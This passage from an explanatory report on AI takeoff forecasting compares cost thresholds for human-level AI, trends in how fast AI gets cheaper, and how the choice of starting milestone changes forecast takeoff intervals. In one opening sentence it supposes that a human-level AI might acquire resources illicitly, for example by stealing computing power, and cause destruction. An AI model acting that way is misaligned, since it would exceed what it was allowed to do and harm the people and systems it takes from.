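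According to AI Impacts (2014), the two thresholds matter for different questions. Any-cost parity matters for how people will respond to human-level AI, and for whether such an AI would acquire resources illicitly and cause destruction. A single system could alarm the public even if it cost ten billion dollars a year to run, and an AI that stole its computing power wouldn't pay for it at all. Human-cost parity matters for whether AI replaces workers, since no employer would replace a $100,000 worker with a $10 million machine that does the same work. It also matters for very fast economic growth and for legitimate AI development turning into an intelligence explosion.

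This division fits the intelligence explosion less neatly than it fits the labour market. A laboratory that can't find more good researchers at the usual salary might pay several times as much for an AI that does the same work. Its research could then speed up before the AI costs as little as a human researcher, though the faster the price is falling, the shorter that lead would be.

### Price, speed and quantity

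Whether a machine is cheaper than a person depends on its speed as well as its hourly cost. A machine that costs ten times a person's hourly wage and takes ten times as long costs 100 times as much per task. AI Impacts gives this as one reason why the delay between the two thresholds is hard to estimate.

The cheapest AI system isn't always the fastest. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests AI agents on questions about an archive of scanned financial records. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $0.62 per attempt on average, Claude Opus 5.5 cost $1.56 and Gemini 4 Argon cost $2.45. But Opus took only about 7 minutes per attempt, while Sol took 13 and Argon 18. Cutting Sol's price wouldn't make it faster. If an AI takes a month to do what a researcher does in a day, running a thousand copies helps only with work they can do in parallel.

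Even if AI could match people at every task, and at a low price, there might not be enough of it to replace them all. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents based on frontier models at the same time. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about four times as long as a full-time employee. Even 33 million agents would therefore work as many hours as about 140 million employees, which is still a small part of the world's workforce.

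In Davidson's Open Philanthropy report, AI can "perform" a task if a single copy can do it, and can "automate" the task only if there are enough copies to replace the workers. Strictly speaking, his AGI only has to perform all cognitive tasks, so one copy would be enough. Both definitions include the condition that adopting the AI would be profitable. Requiring enough copies usually makes less than a year's difference in his simulations.

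The automated coder in the AI Futures Model must instead be able to run on 5% of the project's compute. That can be a generous budget. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 at close to $40 billion a year. Five percent of that is about $2 billion, or $1 million a year per coder for a hypothetical staff of 2,000. If each human coder costs $500,000 a year, the AI could cost twice as much as the people it replaces and still qualify. Epoch AI also reports that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year. At that rate, one year later the same rule would allow about $4 million a year for each of those coders.

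| Definition | Price | Speed | Quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any-cost parity | no limit | no limit | one copy |
| Human-cost parity | no more than a human | usable where a human would be | not stated |
| AI Impacts surveys | cheaper than human workers | not stated | not stated |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | no limit | one of ten scored areas | one copy |
| Davidson, "perform" | profitable to adopt | not stated | one copy |
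| Davidson, "automate" | profitable to adopt | not stated | enough to replace everyone doing the task |
| Automated coder | 5% of the project's compute | fast enough to match the coding staff | enough to replace the project's coders |

### How long the price takes to fall

Suppose that AI costs $R$ times as much as a person for the same work when it reaches any-cost parity, and that its cost then falls by a factor $g$ every year. After $t$ years it costs $R/g^t$ times as much as the person. Human-cost parity arrives when this ratio falls to 1, so

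$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R}{\ln g}$$

| Initial cost relative to a human | 5-fold yearly fall | 10-fold yearly fall | 50-fold yearly fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.4 years | 1.0 years | 0.6 years |
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.0 years | 1.2 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 3.0 years | 1.8 years |
| 100,000 times | 7.2 years | 5.0 years | 2.9 years |

The last row compares a system that costs $10 billion a year with a worker who costs $100,000. The lag depends on the logarithm of the system's starting cost, so even a bad estimate of that cost causes only a limited error in the date. If the cost falls tenfold each year, an estimate that is off by a factor of ten moves the date by one year.

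The formula holds the cost of human work constant. If competition from AI halved wages, AI would have to cost half as much to match them, which would take nearly four more months at the tenfold rate.

The phrase "at any cost" is a problem if spending more on each task can buy a capability early, because the date of any-cost parity then depends on the largest bill anyone could pay. If the price falls tenfold a year, someone willing to pay 100 times the human price gets the capability two years before someone who will pay only the human price, and someone willing to pay 10,000 times gets it four years early.

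Davidson sketches how a developer might make this trade. The developer trains a system with a hundredth of the compute that AGI would need, then runs it on enough chips for 100 billion AGIs. The system might do as much work as one billion AGIs would. Each unit of work then takes 100 times as much computation, but the smaller training run becomes possible 1.8 years sooner if effective compute grows 13-fold a year, as Kwa's figures imply. This only works for tasks on which a weaker system can compensate by computing more, which may not be true of every task.

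### How fast AI gets cheaper

Companies usually charge for AI by the token, a fragment of a word that a language model reads or writes. Epoch AI measured how quickly the price per token fell for models that reached a fixed score on each of six tests. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, and the price of matching GPT-4 on PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. But the fastest falls were the most recent, and Epoch AI was less sure they would last.

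Token prices can be misleading because a newer model may use many more tokens to answer the same question. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies the price of tokens by the number each model used on a test. Its data run from April 2024 to November 2025, and its main estimates exclude any model that an earlier one beat on both score and price. The cost of reaching a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on the science questions and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

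The estimate was least certain for SWE-bench Verified, the test closest to paid work, which asks models to fix problems in real software. Cost fell an estimated 4.7-fold a year, but there were only 13 data points, and the 90% interval ran from a rise in cost to a 32-fold fall. The rate also varied with ability. On the science questions, the cost of reaching the highest band of scores fell 31-fold a year, while the cost of reaching the lowest band fell only 1.7-fold.

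Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI used a similar method in "The Plunging Price of Thought", a September 2026 report. According to the Portuguese news article *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, published by Pplware, they found that the cost of a fixed level of performance had fallen 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on the science questions at an average of $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004 per question.

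The fall wasn't steady, though. It averaged 66% a quarter just after a model first reached a given level and 32% a quarter two years later, which would be about 75-fold and less than 5-fold over a whole year. If the fall slows smoothly from the first rate to the second and then stays there, short lags are shorter than they would be at a constant 13-fold a year, and long lags are longer. A system that starts at 100 times the human cost reaches parity in 1.4 years instead of 1.8, while one that starts at 100,000 times takes 5.7 years instead of 4.5.

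Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* describes a possible cause, which is that sellers may charge a scarcity premium for a new capability until competitors catch up. If so, part of the fall in price comes from the seller's profit rather than the cost of running the AI. A laboratory that uses its own models doesn't pay that premium. Its costs may fall about as fast as the price of models that anyone can download and run, since competition leaves sellers little room for a mark-up on those. In Gundlach and colleagues' data, those prices fell 4.6-fold a year on science and 4.7-fold on mathematics. At those rates, a cost that starts at 100 times the human cost would take three years to match it, although the laboratory might start from a lower figure without the premium.

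*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) finds a much slower fall. It adjusts token prices across the whole market for the models' ability, instead of following the cheapest model that reaches a given score. From January 2025 to July 2026, the adjusted price fell about 40%, or 1.7-fold, a year. Other ways of handling errors in the ability scores give annual falls between 1.4-fold and 2.4-fold. Existing models hardly became cheaper, and nearly all of the fall came from better new models sold at similar prices.

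New models arrive in bursts. Half of Zhu's total price fall came in two months, February and September 2025, and the adjusted price didn't fall at all from January to July 2026. This is a serious problem for the lag formula because most of its predicted lags are only a year or two. A predicted lag of one year could be a few months or closer to two years, depending on when the next cheap model comes out.

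Zhu also tried to measure the price per completed task, the figure needed for a comparison with human workers. Zhu reported a result in the August version of the paper but withdrew it in the November revision. Two of the revision's three series rise and one falls, but all are compatible with no change, so the data don't show whether the price per task is going up or down. Each model's token count comes from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, which Zhu had to apply to every earlier month. The series also include only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Emberson and Roodman's data, so they can't refute the 13-fold estimate either.

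Two other trends would give very long lags. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) estimates that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. The models in a tier can also improve a great deal over time, so these figures probably understate how fast a fixed ability gets cheaper. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* reports that the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown 49% a year since 2023. If models stopped improving on the day of any-cost parity, better chips alone would take more than a decade to cut the cost a hundredfold.

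| Source | What gets cheaper | Yearly fall | Lag from 100 times human cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, token prices | tokens, at a fixed score | 9- to 900-fold | 2.1 to 0.7 years |
| Emberson and Roodman | answers, at a fixed score | 13-fold | 1.8 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | running a test, at a fixed score | 5- to 10-fold | 2.9 to 2.0 years |
| Zhu | tokens, adjusted for ability | 1.4- to 2.4-fold | 13.5 to 5.2 years |
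| Du | tokens, by tier of model | 1.6- to 1.9-fold | 10.3 to 7.3 years |
| Epoch AI, chips | computation | 1.5-fold | 11.5 years |

An employer who wants to replace a person needs the cheapest AI that can do the job, so I think the best guides are the two estimates of how fast the total cost of reaching a fixed score falls. They suggest that an AI that starts out costing a hundred times as much as a person would take two or three years to match the person's cost. But both estimates rely mainly on tests with clear right answers, and developers may have trained models specifically to do well on those tests, so the cost of doing a real job could fall more slowly.

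Human-level AI might also raise its own price. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* argued that a shortage of computing power was probably near and would make frontier capabilities more expensive. An AI that could do most people's jobs would greatly increase demand for computing power. If suppliers couldn't add chips quickly enough, employers might bid the price up towards the wages of the people they hoped to replace, even if the AI cost very little to run.

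### The rising cost of the best models

The philosopher Toby Ord has argued that recent progress brings lasting running costs. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) summarises his argument and replies to it. Developers have improved models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. Ord thinks this helps mainly by letting models make good use of longer outputs, so users have to pay for more computation. They pay that cost on every task, whereas a developer pays for training once and can spread the cost over all its users. Ord also estimates that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computation at the time of use.

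Epoch AI agrees that the first uses of a new capability can be expensive, but expects the price to fall quickly. In April 2025, one model needed about 43 million tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, another needed only about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, but the total cost still fell about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year. Epoch AI also thinks that Ord's figure of 10,000 rests on too few data points and that better training methods could lower it.

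Epoch AI imagines an AI that can at first build the web interface for a complex economic model for $50,000. If the price falls tenfold each year, the same work would cost $5,000 after one year and $500 after two. If a programmer would charge $5,000 (an invented fee), human-cost parity comes one year after any-cost parity. Epoch AI admits that the price decline may slow, since very small models may never make good general agents, and models trained to imitate larger ones seem more brittle.

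Ord and Epoch AI are largely talking about different prices. In the lag formula, Ord's argument is about $R$, the starting cost, and Epoch AI's reply is about $g$, the rate at which that cost falls. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a test rose 3- to 18-fold a year, even though the cost of reaching a fixed score fell sharply. On the science questions, higher spending accounted for about half of the measured progress. If the cost of the best models keeps rising this fast and human-level AI comes a year later than expected, its starting cost could be 3 to 18 times as high. If that cost then fell tenfold a year, the lag would be 6 to 15 months longer.

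Epoch AI has the stronger argument about human-cost parity, because the human level is fixed and AI can keep getting cheaper at reaching it. But in AI research, a laboratory racing to build a better system wants the best model available, and each new best model may start out expensive again. The burden Ord describes could therefore slow research for years after the price of human-level work has collapsed.

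### When price adds no lag

The lag formula assumes that AI can do all human work before it can do so cheaply. But AI is often far cheaper than people at the tasks it can do, and is held back by the tasks it can't do yet. The most expensive of the three agents in *TreasuryQA Bench* cost $2.45 per attempt, which would pay for only about five minutes of human work at $30 an hour. Yet when Epoch AI asked in October 2026 whether AI could automate AI research and development, it answered "Not yet".

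In this example, whose dates are invented, price may add nothing to the lag. As with the skills in a job, only the last task to reach each threshold matters, so the lag runs from the date when AI can do every task at any cost to the date when it can do them all at human cost.

| Task | Possible at any cost | Possible at human cost |
|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2025 | 2025 |
| Designing experiments | 2027 | 2029 |
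| Choosing research directions | 2031 | 2031 |

By 2031, AI can do all three tasks at human cost, with no lag after it can first do them all at any price. Experimental design took two years to fall to human cost, but this caused no delay because people were still choosing the research directions. If choosing research directions had started at 100 times the human cost and become ten times cheaper each year, human-cost parity would have come in 2033. An expensive task delays parity only if it still costs more than a human when AI can first do the last task.

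The important question is how much the last tasks to be automated will cost when AI can first do them. If a better-trained AI can do them almost as easily as other tasks, they will probably be cheap. Davidson's takeoff model works this way, and implies that AI will do tasks for much less than people charge. A developer with enough chips to train such an AI could also run many copies of it.

The last tasks could be expensive to automate if AI manages them only by computing for a very long time. Gundlach and colleagues report that OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task when it ran o3 at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. If a person would solve one for $5, the AI cost 600 times as much, and it would need 2.8 years to match the person's price if its own price fell tenfold each year. If Ord is right about how models have been improving, the last tasks are more likely to resemble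 these puzzles.

### Failed attempts and checking

The price of an attempt can be much lower than the price of a finished job. *WorkFactory* (2026), a paper on training AI agents for professional work, calculates an average cost per task but leaves out trials with execution errors and tasks that the agent never completed. That is reasonable for comparing how many tokens different models use, but an employer pays for the failures too. If ten runs cost $1 each and four of them crash, each completed run costs $1.67.

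Somebody also has to find out whether a completed run is any good. Let $c$ be the cost of one attempt, $v$ the cost of checking it, $p$ the chance that it succeeds, and $h$ the cost of having a person do the task. Suppose checking always catches a failure, and the employer then gives the task to a person. The expected cost is $c + v + (1-p)h$, which is no more than $h$ when

$$c + v \le ph$$

The condition is the same if the employer keeps rerunning the AI until it succeeds, provided the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed.

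Suppose a person does a job for $100, and an AI attempts it for $1 and succeeds 70% of the time. If checking the AI's work costs $20 and the person redoes the failed jobs, the expected cost is $51, and the employer saves almost half. If checking costs $75, the expected cost is $106. Each AI attempt still costs 1% as much as the person, but the AI hasn't reached human-cost parity, and making it free would save only $1. To reach parity, it has to succeed more often or its work has to become cheaper to check.

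With these costs included, the lag formula becomes

$$\text{lag} = \frac{\ln R - \ln(p - v/h)}{\ln g}$$

where $R$ is now the initial cost of one attempt relative to the cost of a person. The table takes an attempt that starts at 100 times the human cost and becomes ten times cheaper each year, and holds the success rate and the cost of checking constant.

| Success rate | Free checking | Checking costs 20% of the human price | Checking costs 50% of the human price |
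|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 years | 2.1 years | 2.3 years |
| 70% | 2.2 years | 2.3 years | 2.7 years |
| 50% | 2.3 years | 2.5 years | never |

Moderate costs of checking and failure delay the point when AI is as cheap as a human by only a few months, because the price of AI falls so fast. But if checking costs as much as the AI is expected to save, falling prices alone will never get it there.

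Employers also check people's work, so $v$ should include only the additional checking that AI requires. For code with good automatic tests, this may be close to nothing. It is higher where people have to read the results, as Anthropic's staff do when they review code. If other AI systems could do the checking reliably, its cost would fall along with the price of tokens. The damage from failures that checks miss is a further cost, which might be trivial for a photo caption but could outweigh all the savings in surgery.

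In research, failed experiments can cost far more than the researcher's time, so a free AI can be more expensive to use than a paid human. Suppose each idea costs $1 million to test. If a person needs $10,000 worth of time to come up with each idea and one in five works, each success costs $5.05 million. If an AI produces ideas for free but only one in ten works, each success costs $10 million, about twice as much.

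## One course of events timed from different starts

Published takeoff forecasts usually define a milestone by the humans AI is compared with, the tasks it must cover and the price. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, a simulation released in December 2025 and revised in 2026, is especially useful for comparing starting thresholds because it has several milestones on the way to superintelligence. Each run gives a date for every milestone it reaches, so we can measure the time from any of them to the same endpoint within that run.

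### What the milestones require

An AI counts as an *automated coder* if, placed in a leading AI company today and allowed to use 5% of the company's compute, it would get as much coding done by itself as the human coders there would without any AI. It has to match that one company's programmers as a group, but it doesn't have to know what is worth programming.

The *superhuman AI researcher* can automate all of AI research. Besides coding, it needs what the AI Futures Project calls research taste, which is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and learning from the results. Its taste must match what the company's would be if every researcher were as skilled as the best one, and it may spend only 1% of the company's compute on this.

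A *top-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, an AI meets this standard if it could fully automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, assuming it arrived today and had a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare.

This test seems easier to meet than the definition. To take over someone's job, an AI has to do it about as well as the person who has it now, who usually isn't a top expert in the field. Read literally, the test is closer to parity with the typical practitioner. It also leaves out physical work, and the 5% of remote jobs that the AI is allowed to fail at could include the most demanding research posts.

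The test allows the AI a lot of compute. The AI must be able to do any tenth of the jobs with no more than half of the country's AI compute. At that limit, doing all the jobs at once would take about five times as much AI compute as the country has.

To count as *superintelligence*, an AI must do 95% of remote jobs far better than any human. In each job, its lead over the best human must be twice the best human's lead over the median professional, measured in standard deviations. If, for illustration, the best human is four standard deviations above the median, superintelligence is twelve above it. So the endpoint also depends on a choice of reference humans. The median here is that of a hypothetical profession in which everyone who took the SAT, an American college entrance exam, had trained for the job.

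Before this model, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project published *Takeoff Forecast* (2025) to accompany *AI 2027*, the group's scenario of very fast AI progress. *Takeoff Forecast* started the clock at the *superhuman coder*, a stricter milestone than the automated coder. A superhuman coder must do the work of the company's best coder 30 times as fast, and the company must be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers. The forecast's superhuman AI researcher had to meet the same requirements for speed and number of copies. The AI Futures Model keeps the name "superhuman AI researcher" but drops these requirements, so the name marks an earlier starting point than it did in *Takeoff Forecast*.

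| Milestone | Reference humans | Task coverage | Cost limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | one company's coding staff | all of the company's coding | 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman coder (AI 2027) | the company's best coder, 30 times as fast and with 30 times as many copies as researchers | all coding in AI research | 5% of its compute |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Model) | the company's best researcher | all of AI research | 1% of its compute for research taste, 5% for coding |
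| Top-expert-dominating AI | top experts in the definition, job-holders in the test | 95% of remote jobs | half of US AI compute for a tenth of the jobs |

None of these milestones requires human-cost parity, because each caps the share of compute the AI may use rather than comparing the AI's price with a wage.

### Forecasts from the automated coder

With Lifland's settings, the model gives a 26% chance that superintelligence follows the automated coder in less than one year and a 43% chance in less than three. Lifland adjusts for things the model leaves out, and his own forecasts are 30% and 60%. His median is therefore between one and three years, while the model's is more than three.

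He raises the three-year figure much more than the one-year figure. One of his main reasons is that AI could also automate chip design, chip production and much of the economy, and this automation would take longer to have an effect than better software would. He also expects companies with vast amounts of AI labour to move towards research that needs less compute.

Starting the clock at the superhuman coder rather than the automated coder gives a higher chance of a fast takeoff. With the same settings, AI Futures Project reports a 38% chance of getting from the superhuman coder to superintelligence within the AI 2027 median of about a year. The chance of a takeoff within a year of the automated coder was 26%. The comparison is rough because "about a year" isn't exact, but the difference is large for two milestones that both amount to automating coding.

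The forecasts from the automated coder also set a minimum probability for forecasts from later milestones. If a run takes less than three years from the automated coder to superintelligence, it takes less than three years from any milestone in between. So if top-expert-dominating AI comes after the automated coder, Lifland's forecast implies at least a 60% chance that superintelligence follows it within three years. The same minimum applies to the superhuman AI researcher, which by definition must also qualify as an automated coder. From that milestone, the model's runs range from a takeoff of months to an intelligence explosion that fizzles out and needs more compute to reach superintelligence.

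People who discuss these forecasts don't all start "takeoff" at the same milestone. Kwa's note for METR starts it at the superhuman AI researcher and places the automated coder's arrival before it. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an 80,000 Hours podcast interview with Kokotajlo, equate takeoff with the full automation of AI research. Lifland's 30% and 60% forecasts start from the automated coder. Reading them as forecasts from full automation would make him seem to expect a slower takeoff than he does.

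### When the automated coder arrives

In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their medians for top-expert-dominating AI also moved about a year and a half earlier. When the start and a later milestone both move earlier by similar amounts, the time between them needn't change much.

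The difference between two of these medians needn't be the typical lag between the milestones, because each median can come from a different run of the simulation. For example, Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder is mid-2028, and a reader's comment on the cross-posted *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* took its charts to give an even chance of top-expert-dominating AI by July 2029. Those dates are about a year apart, but the typical lag within a run could be shorter or longer.

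In an invented example, three worlds are equally likely. In the first, the automated coder arrives in 2028 and superintelligence follows six years later, in 2034. In the second, the automated coder arrives in 2030 and superintelligence in 2031. In the third, they arrive in 2032 and 2033. The median dates for the automated coder and superintelligence, 2030 and 2033, are three years apart, but the takeoff interval is only one year in two of the three worlds.

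The arrival of the automated coder will also be hard to recognise. The April update describes it as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Another commenter pointed out that this preference may never become clear, because companies can keep both.

The original model dated the milestone by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Kwa objected that one setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last, could move the predicted date of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, AI Futures Project added two other methods, based on company revenue and on how much AI speeds up coding. All three methods gave quite similar dates, which the group found somewhat encouraging.

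Kokotajlo estimated that AI had made coding twice as fast, and that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months. He guessed that the automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and puts the automated coder in spring 2028. The full model's median requirement is a 32-fold speed-up, which would take three or four months longer.

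A reader of the August update objected that a speed-up doesn't show whether AI could work alone. If AI multiplies the output of human coders by 20, its output without them could still be zero. This is a problem for using speed as the starting threshold, since the definition is about replacing the coders. It matters less if the tasks that still need people run out as the speed-up grows, which is an assumption of the full model.

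### The stage method in AI 2027

The 2025 forecast divides the takeoff into stages, which makes it easy to see how the choice of start changes the interval. It adds a *superintelligent AI researcher*, which is vastly better than the best human at AI research, between the superhuman AI researcher and superintelligence.

For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland first estimate how long human researchers would take to complete it without AI's help or any increase in compute. They then estimate how many times faster AI would make software progress at the start and end of the stage. A simulation combines these estimates to calculate how much calendar time the stage would take.

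They put the human time from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher at four years, with a 15% chance that it is zero because the first superhuman coder is already as good at research. To estimate the next stage, they assume that it has taken 10 years of research to match the median researcher at a leading company and will take another five to match the best. Total research then grows by a factor of 1.5, from 10 years to 15. They define the superintelligent AI researcher as twice as far above the best researcher as the best is above the median, so total research must grow by that factor two more times:

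$$15 \times 1.5^2 - 15 \approx 19 \text{ years}$$

If getting from the median to the best took ten years instead of five, total research would double, and the next stage would take $20 \times 2^2 - 20 = 60$ years. A similar calculation for the stage from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence gives a median of 95 years, with an 80% interval of 2.4 to a million years.

The speed-ups rest mainly on judgement and small surveys. Kokotajlo and Lifland suppose that superhuman coders make coding about 100 times as fast but research only five times as fast, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for results. For the superhuman AI researcher, they start by supposing that everyone thinks 30 times as fast. Each researcher then has a thirtieth of the compute for each hour of thinking, which they estimate cuts progress to 22% of what it would otherwise be, so research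 goes about seven times as fast. Having 30 times as many researchers makes research another three times as fast, and making every researcher as good as the best adds a factor of 2.5. They roughly halve the result because copies of one AI may share its blind spots, which leaves 26, and they round this to 25.

Another method, which multiplied separate guesses about each benefit, gave a 417-fold speed-up. Kokotajlo and Lifland felt this was too high and set it aside. Their survey about the value of the best researchers had eight respondents, all friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. They extrapolated from the responses to a 250-fold speed-up for the superintelligent AI researcher, and from there to 2,000-fold for superintelligence.

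A short formula comes close to the simulation's medians. Let $H$ be the human time for a stage, and suppose AI's speed-up rises from $m_1$ to $m_2$ by the same percentage with each equal step of progress. The calendar time is then

$$H \int_0^1 \frac{dx}{m_1 (m_2/m_1)^x} = H \, \frac{1/m_1 - 1/m_2}{\ln(m_2/m_1)}$$

| Stage | Human time | Speed-up | Time by the formula | Median in the simulation |
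|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.40 years | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman AI researcher to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.30 years | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | 0.16 years |

The simulation gives a lower median than the formula for the stage that starts at the superhuman coder, partly because of the 15% chance that the stage takes no time.

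The formula gives 0.86 years for the whole takeoff. Getting from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher is 3% of the human work but takes nearly half of the calendar time, because AI helps least at that stage. Getting from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence is 81% of the work but takes less than a fifth of the time. Starting the clock at the superhuman AI researcher instead of the superhuman coder therefore cuts the interval from about ten months to five and a half.

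A stage is shorter than the one before it when AI's average speed-up has grown by a larger factor than the amount of work. In this forecast, the work grows about fivefold from each stage to the next, while the average speed-up grows six- to ninefold. The milestones therefore get closer together as superintelligence approaches, so moving the start from one milestone to the next changes the measured length of takeoff more when those milestones are early.

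The table below lists the forecasts by starting point. Its rows come from two models that define superintelligence slightly differently, so the difference between two rows isn't the lag between their starting points.

| Start | Forecast | Time to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | 26% under one year, 43% under three |
| Automated coder | Lifland's own view | 30% under one year, 60% under three |
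| Superhuman coder | AI Futures Model, Lifland's settings | 38% under about one year |
| Superhuman coder | AI 2027 | median of about one year |
| Superhuman AI researcher | AI 2027 | two stages, with medians of 0.3 and 0.16 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI 2027 | median of 0.16 years |
| Top-expert-dominating AI | Lifland's own view | at least 30% under one year and 60% under three, if it follows the automated coder |

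The medians for the three stages in AI 2027 add up to 0.76 years, less than the median of about a year for the whole takeoff. Each of the two later stages has at least a 10% chance of taking more than 50 years, and one slow stage is enough to make the whole takeoff long.

Subtracting the forecast's median dates would be even more misleading. If the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, the median dates for the later milestones are July 2027, November 2027 and April 2028. The gaps are four, four and five months, so progress seems to slow down at the end. But the median time for the last step, from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence, is only two months.

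### When progress slows down instead

The milestones fall close together only if AI's speed-up keeps growing. If it reached 25-fold with the superhuman AI researcher and then stopped rising, the remaining 114 years of human work would take 4.6 years. Starting the clock at the superhuman AI researcher instead of the superhuman coder would then shorten the takeoff interval by only 8%, from 5.0 years to 4.6.

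Kokotajlo and Lifland asked professional forecasters from FutureSearch, a forecasting company, about the same milestones, and the forecasters expected less help from AI. Their combined median was 0.55 years from superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher and one year from there to superintelligent AI researcher. They estimated that the later stage would take 11.5 years of human work, compared with Kokotajlo and Lifland's 19. Dividing the work by the calendar time gives an average speed-up of roughly 12-fold for that stage, compared with more than 60-fold in AI 2027. Only three or four forecasters took part, and their intervals were wide.

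Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI objected more generally that AI research depends so much on experiments and data that any software explosion would probably slow down soon after it began, with less than a tenfold gain in efficiency. Kokotajlo and Lifland agreed that these limits matter but expected larger returns to research. They measure the returns by how many times the value of AI's labour doubles for each doubling of total research effort, and they thought this number would probably stay well above one, so that progress would keep accelerating. They answered a separate objection, that unautomated steps set a fixed limit on the speed-up, by arguing that AI could get much better at choosing experiments. An AI that picks experiments that are several times as valuable speeds up research even if each one takes as long to run as before. This is a good answer, but it is very uncertain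 how much better the choice of experiments can get.

The AI Futures Model examines this uncertainty through the length of successive doublings. Let $b$ be the time that one doubling of AI's research speed-up takes, divided by the time the previous one took. If the first doubling takes $d$ months, then $n$ doublings take

$$d \, \frac{1 - b^n}{1 - b}$$

months, or $dn$ if $b$ is 1. The next table assumes that superintelligence is eight doublings away and that the first takes six months. Both figures are invented.

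| Start of the clock | b = 0.7 | b = 1 | b = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first doubling | 19 months | 48 months | 99 months |
| After two doublings | 9 months | 36 months | 86 months |
| After four doublings | 4 months | 24 months | 67 months |
| After six doublings | 1 month | 12 months | 39 months |

When each doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, moving the start past the first two doublings cuts the takeoff interval by more than half. When each takes 20% longer than the one before, the same move cuts the interval by only 13%, and moving the start among later doublings has a larger effect. Moving it from the fourth doubling to the sixth takes 27 months off the interval, compared with about two months in the first case.

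AI Futures Project says AI 2027 implied a $b$ of about 0.7. In the newer model's median case, $b$ is 1.2 if only research taste improves. Doublings get faster in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they speed up at least as sharply as in AI 2027. Takeoff is usually faster than $b$ alone suggests, because the model also includes growth in compute and better automated coding.

Most of the change came from a lower estimate of how quickly AI's research taste improves. The group had worked backwards to its AI 2027 estimate from a guess about how long one stage would take humans, but it based the new model's estimate on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various measures. So the time AI has taken to get from typical to top human performance affects this forecast even when the clock starts later.

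Newer evidence suggests AI's research taste may be improving faster than that. According to the August 2026 update, preliminary results from P-Zero Research showed Claude Opus 5 matching expert humans at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland slightly raised his estimate of how fast taste is improving after seeing the group's work. If AI has expert taste by the time it can replace the coders, the lag between the automated coder and the superhuman AI researcher could be very short. But researchers often have to judge ideas whose value nobody can check quickly, and the P-Zero tasks don't test that.

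The same update made very fast takeoffs less likely by allowing for the time needed to train a model with each new batch of software improvements. A fixed delay lengthens short stages by the largest proportion. If each of the three AI 2027 stages took an extra three months for training (an invented figure), the takeoff would last 1.6 years instead of 0.86. The time from superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence would rise from 19% of the total to 26%, so the milestones would be less crowded.

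AI Futures Project also said that its forecasts assume AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible. If work paused and then resumed at the same pace, only the intervals that began before the pause would lengthen.

### How a different start can reverse a ranking

Within one course of events, a later start always gives a shorter takeoff interval. Between two courses of events, changing the start can also change which takeoff is faster. The next table gives times in years for two invented worlds. Collective parity here means parity with all the world's researchers.

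| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Typical-worker parity to top-expert parity | 3 | 1 |
| Top-expert parity to collective parity | 1 | 2 |
| Collective parity to superintelligence | 1 | 1 |
| **Interval from typical-worker parity** | **5** | **4** |
| **Interval from top-expert parity** | **2** | **3** |
| **Interval from collective parity** | **1** | **1** |

World B has the faster takeoff if timed from typical-worker parity, World A does if timed from top-expert parity, and the two are equal if timed from collective parity. Suppose both worlds reach typical-worker parity in 2030. World B then gets superintelligence in 2034 and World A gets it in 2035. World B's takeoff is still slower when timed from top-expert parity, because it reached that point two years earlier than World A but reached superintelligence only one year earlier.

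World A takes two years longer than World B to get from typical-worker parity to top-expert parity, but one year less from there to the end of takeoff. Its takeoff is therefore one year slower than World B's if the clock starts at typical-worker parity, and one year faster if it starts at top-expert parity. The ranking reverses in this way when one world is slower between the two starts and faster after the later one, but by less. If every stage were shorter in one world, that world would have the faster takeoff from any start.

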